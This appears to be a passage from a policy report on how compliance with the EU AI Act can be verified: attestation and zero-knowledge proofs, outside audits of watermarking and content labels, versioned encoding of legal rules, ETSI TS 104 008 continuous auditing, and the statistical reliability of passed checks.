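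Taking results directly from the test software removes typing errors and some of the temptation to misreport them. But the firm also controls the test software, and it may not want to give its model to a customer who could check the results. Two techniques could let outsiders verify some claims without seeing the model.

One is attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what it is running. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the model and its code and signs it with a secret key. If the hash from the bias test matches the hash at the bank, both used the same model. Any change to the model produces a different hash, so each new version would need a new test.

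*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers such methods for treaties, rates self-reported evaluations as giving very little confidence on their own. In June 2025 it estimated that a way to prove the tested and deployed models are the same was one to four years away. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the cryptography well established but found only partial product support from one large vendor. Google Cloud rents out machines with sealed environments, but customers who call its Gemini models over the internet can't get an attestation, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. The provider of a CV sorter built on one of these companies' models therefore couldn't prove which model produced the rankings.

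The hardware may also be too weak for this purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip already has built-in keys and remote attestation, which cloud companies use to protect customers from each other. This is still far from attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip, though the gap is narrowing. An AI provider has fewer resources than a state, but if it runs its own servers, it also has physical access to the chip.

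The other technique is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) builds such proofs into developing and running AI models. For example, an auditor could send the firm 500 test CVs, and the firm would return the scores with a proof that they came from a particular model, without revealing the model itself. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and the paper recommends the full method for audits on demand, not for constant monitoring.

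Both techniques can prove what a model computed, such as the scores it gave to 500 CVs, but not that the CVs resemble the bank's applicants or that a recruiter looked at the ranking before rejecting anyone. They would help customers and business partners more than authorities, which have the power to inspect a system themselves.

### What outsiders found when they looked for marks

Marks on AI-generated content are easier to check from outside because anyone can generate an image and inspect the file. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators this way, making at least two images with each. It found machine-readable marks in 19, although five of those marked only some of their images. Nine put a visible label on their images, but users could remove it in five of them, sometimes by paying for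 a subscription.

The duty to mark did not apply yet, so the missing marks were not breaches. But the audit shows that a supplier's claim can be unreliable. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark in some of their models, but many systems built on those models produced images with no detectable watermark. A provider that copied the model maker's statement into its own documentation could easily have been wrong. Rijsbosch and colleagues also had to rely partly on such statements, because some companies, including Meta, had not released a detector for their watermarks.

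Social media platforms have made their own promises to label AI content. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit published in March 2026, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some of the failures were due to the generators. Meta did not seem to attach signed C2PA metadata to images from its own tool, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard. An earlier Indicator audit of 516 posts also found repeated failures on five major platforms. These figures show how well the platforms kept their promises, but they don't measure compliance with the Act, because Article 50(2) binds the providers of generators and not the platforms.

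On 12 August 2026, ten days after the marking duty began for new systems, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

Text is harder to audit. Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark all their text, using a method based on Google's SynthID-Text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) could not test this claim because there was no public detector, so they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 39% of marked 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages.

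A provider could therefore truthfully document that it watermarks all free-form text over the code of practice's 200-token limit and pass a check of its settings, even though its detector missed most of the shorter texts. A stronger setting or a better detector might catch many more. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector and the setting that leaves the quality of each answer unchanged, which they believe providers use too. Detection on computer code was barely better than chance. They treat this as a gap in compliance, but the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty.

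Nemecek and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't verify either the companies' assurances or their critics' complaints. Providers could fix part of this with little effort by publishing sample answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no. They could also disclose whether they switch the watermark off for highly predictable text. Only an auditor with inside access could check other claims, such as Anthropic's statement that its watermark can't identify users. If a company gave each customer a different secret key, it could trace a text by seeing which key matched, and no outside test would reveal this. No body exists yet to carry out or accredit such an audit.

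### Rules with dates attached

Encoded rules also become outdated when the law changes and nobody updates them. Paul and Nandy's paper on Governance-as-Code, posted in September 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the day the high-risk rules take full effect, although the Digital Omnibus had moved the date in July. A reader can look up the new date, but a release gate with the old date encoded would keep applying it.

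Tao and colleagues recommend a versioned base of legal rules, each linked to its source. The encoder adds a new version when the law changes and keeps the old one. For the duty to keep logs, two versions would look like this:

```
DUTY         keep logs for at least six months (Annex III systems)

VERSION 1    source         Regulation (EU) 2024/1689
             in force       1 August 2024 to 26 July 2026
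             duty starts    2 August 2026

VERSION 2    source         Regulation (EU) 2026/1744
             in force       27 July 2026 onwards
             duty starts    2 December 2027
```

Each version needs two kinds of date because a law can be in force long before its duties bind anyone. Suppose the CV-sorting firm deleted a three-month-old log on 10 September 2026. The program selects the version in force that day and reports that the duty does not apply until December 2027. With only version 1, it would have reported a breach. Version 1 never bound anyone, since its replacement took effect six days before the duty was due to start. Version 1 is still worth keeping because an auditor may ask why the firm's plan from May 2026 gave an August deadline. The firm can then run that version to show that the plan was right when it was written.

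A duty sometimes needs more than one start date. Nemecek and colleagues write that the marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, which is correct for a generator launched after that date. A generator already on the market had until 2 December. The rule must therefore also include the date each system went on the market.

Stored answers can become outdated when the rules change. A manufacturer may have recorded in 2025 that its quality-control software was a safety component. The Omnibus has since narrowed the definition of that term, so someone has to answer the question again even though the software has not changed. If the manufacturer records which version of the definition each answer used, a program can list every answer that needs review after an amendment.

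Software will keep applying outdated rules until someone marks them as outdated. Giving rules a review date would limit the damage. For example, the Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law makes some of the Act's requirements unnecessary. Whoever encodes the Act could make the affected rules return "unknown" after that date until a lawyer has confirmed them. This would be inconvenient, but less harmful than a check that applies old law without warning.

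### What a result counts for in law

A provider that assesses its own system can include the results of automated checks in the technical documentation and in its quality management records. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, which makes it responsible for compliance whatever the results. Passing its own tests does not create a presumption of conformity, even if the tests implement a harmonised standard, because the presumption comes from following the standard itself.

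An outside assessor has more reason than the provider to doubt the provider's test results. Under Annex VII, the assessor examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests aren't satisfactory, the assessor has to run its own. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue that the procedures for certifying AI products largely exist, but that tools and metrics for testing them are still in development. An assessor may therefore know the procedure and still have no established way to judge whether a bias test was adequate.

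A company can offer a passed check to an authority as evidence of compliance, but the check does not excuse a breach. It may still affect the penalty, because Article 99 lists negligence and the technical and organisational measures a company took among the factors in setting a fine. Dated records of regular tests would help a company that made an honest mistake, but they would count against one that released its software despite a failed test, because they would show that it knew about the failure.

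No authority can yet have ruled on automated evidence for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For the marking of synthetic content, *Watermarking* (2026) reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidelines call the code of practice "the only Union-wide recognised practical framework for demonstrating compliance". That statement gives providers a reason to use the code's methods instead of inventing their own, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular software, and Article 50 remains the binding standard.

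### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

The most detailed official method for automated evidence is a technical specification from the standards organisation ETSI. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), known as TS 104 008, describes how to replace occasional audits with repeated automatic ones. The provider first collects all the requirements that apply to a system. It then turns them into measurements in several steps. For the CV sorter, one chain of steps might be:

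```
QUALITY        avoidance of unwanted bias
RISK           suitable women miss the shortlist more often than men
REQUIREMENT    the gap between suitable men and women stays small
METRIC         difference in shortlisting rates, in percentage points
MEASUREMENT    computed weekly from a labelled sample; limit: 3 points
```

All of this goes into a machine-readable file that also configures the audit software. Each new round starts on a schedule, after an update, or at a sign of trouble, such as a sudden change in the incoming data. The software takes the measurements, compares them with the limits and produces a report with the evidence attached. The provider can use the report for its own assessment or give it to an outside body. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically as new evidence arrives.

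The specification requires several things that the online checkers and many release gates lack. The provider has to justify each limit by the system's intended use, state how often it measures and how long it keeps the evidence, and describe the uncertainty in the measurements, including any that comes from AI in the testing tool. Stakeholders have to approve the method again if the law changes or the system changes significantly. A provider can also query its suppliers' audit results automatically, which would help the CV-sorting firm with its bought-in model. But if a supplier's result is wrong, the error carries over into every customer's audit.

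ETSI has the provider choose the requirements, metrics and limits and supply the evidence. In a self-assessment, the provider is also the auditor. An outside auditor is to verify or formally accept the provider's choices "where applicable". If the provider accepts a risk, that risk is no longer part of the assessment. Article 9 already lets providers judge which remaining risks are acceptable, so a firm could accept the risk to women with career breaks and then pass every audit without measuring it again.

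Paul and Nandy point out that following TS 104 008 creates no presumption of conformity, because it is not a harmonised standard, and that it defines no triggers specific to language models. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) called the specification a new standard "aligned with the EU AI Act", which a buyer could easily take to mean more than it does. ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly require this method, but expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment.

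### Measuring how often a pass is right

None of the studies so far measures how often a passed check is correct on real systems. Measuring this would require high-risk systems already in use and experts with access to the software, its logs and the people who work with it. The experts would judge each duty separately without seeing the program's results. Two teams should examine each system, because lawyers disagree, and researchers should report a case as disputed when the teams differ.

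The researchers could also plant faults in copies of the files: a misread clause, test results from an older model, a superseded date. This would show which kinds of error the program misses. An overall accuracy figure would hide this, and it would also hide how much the value of a pass depends on who takes the test. Suppose a program catches 90% of systems that breach a duty and wrongly fails 10% of those that comply:

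| Systems in breach, out of 100 | In breach but passed | Compliant and passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 81 | 1% |
| 30 | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| 70 | 7 | 27 | 21% |

The program is equally good in every row, but a pass is much weaker evidence of compliance where most systems are in breach. Firms that volunteer for a study are probably more careful than average, so a trial with volunteers would make passes look more trustworthy than they are.

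The study would also need a fairly large sample. As with the chatbot answers, if inspectors found no breaches in 59 systems that passed, up to 5% of passes could still plausibly be wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 passed systems with no breaches. From December 2027, authorities could gather such a sample by selecting some systems for inspection at random and running the program on each one before inspecting it.
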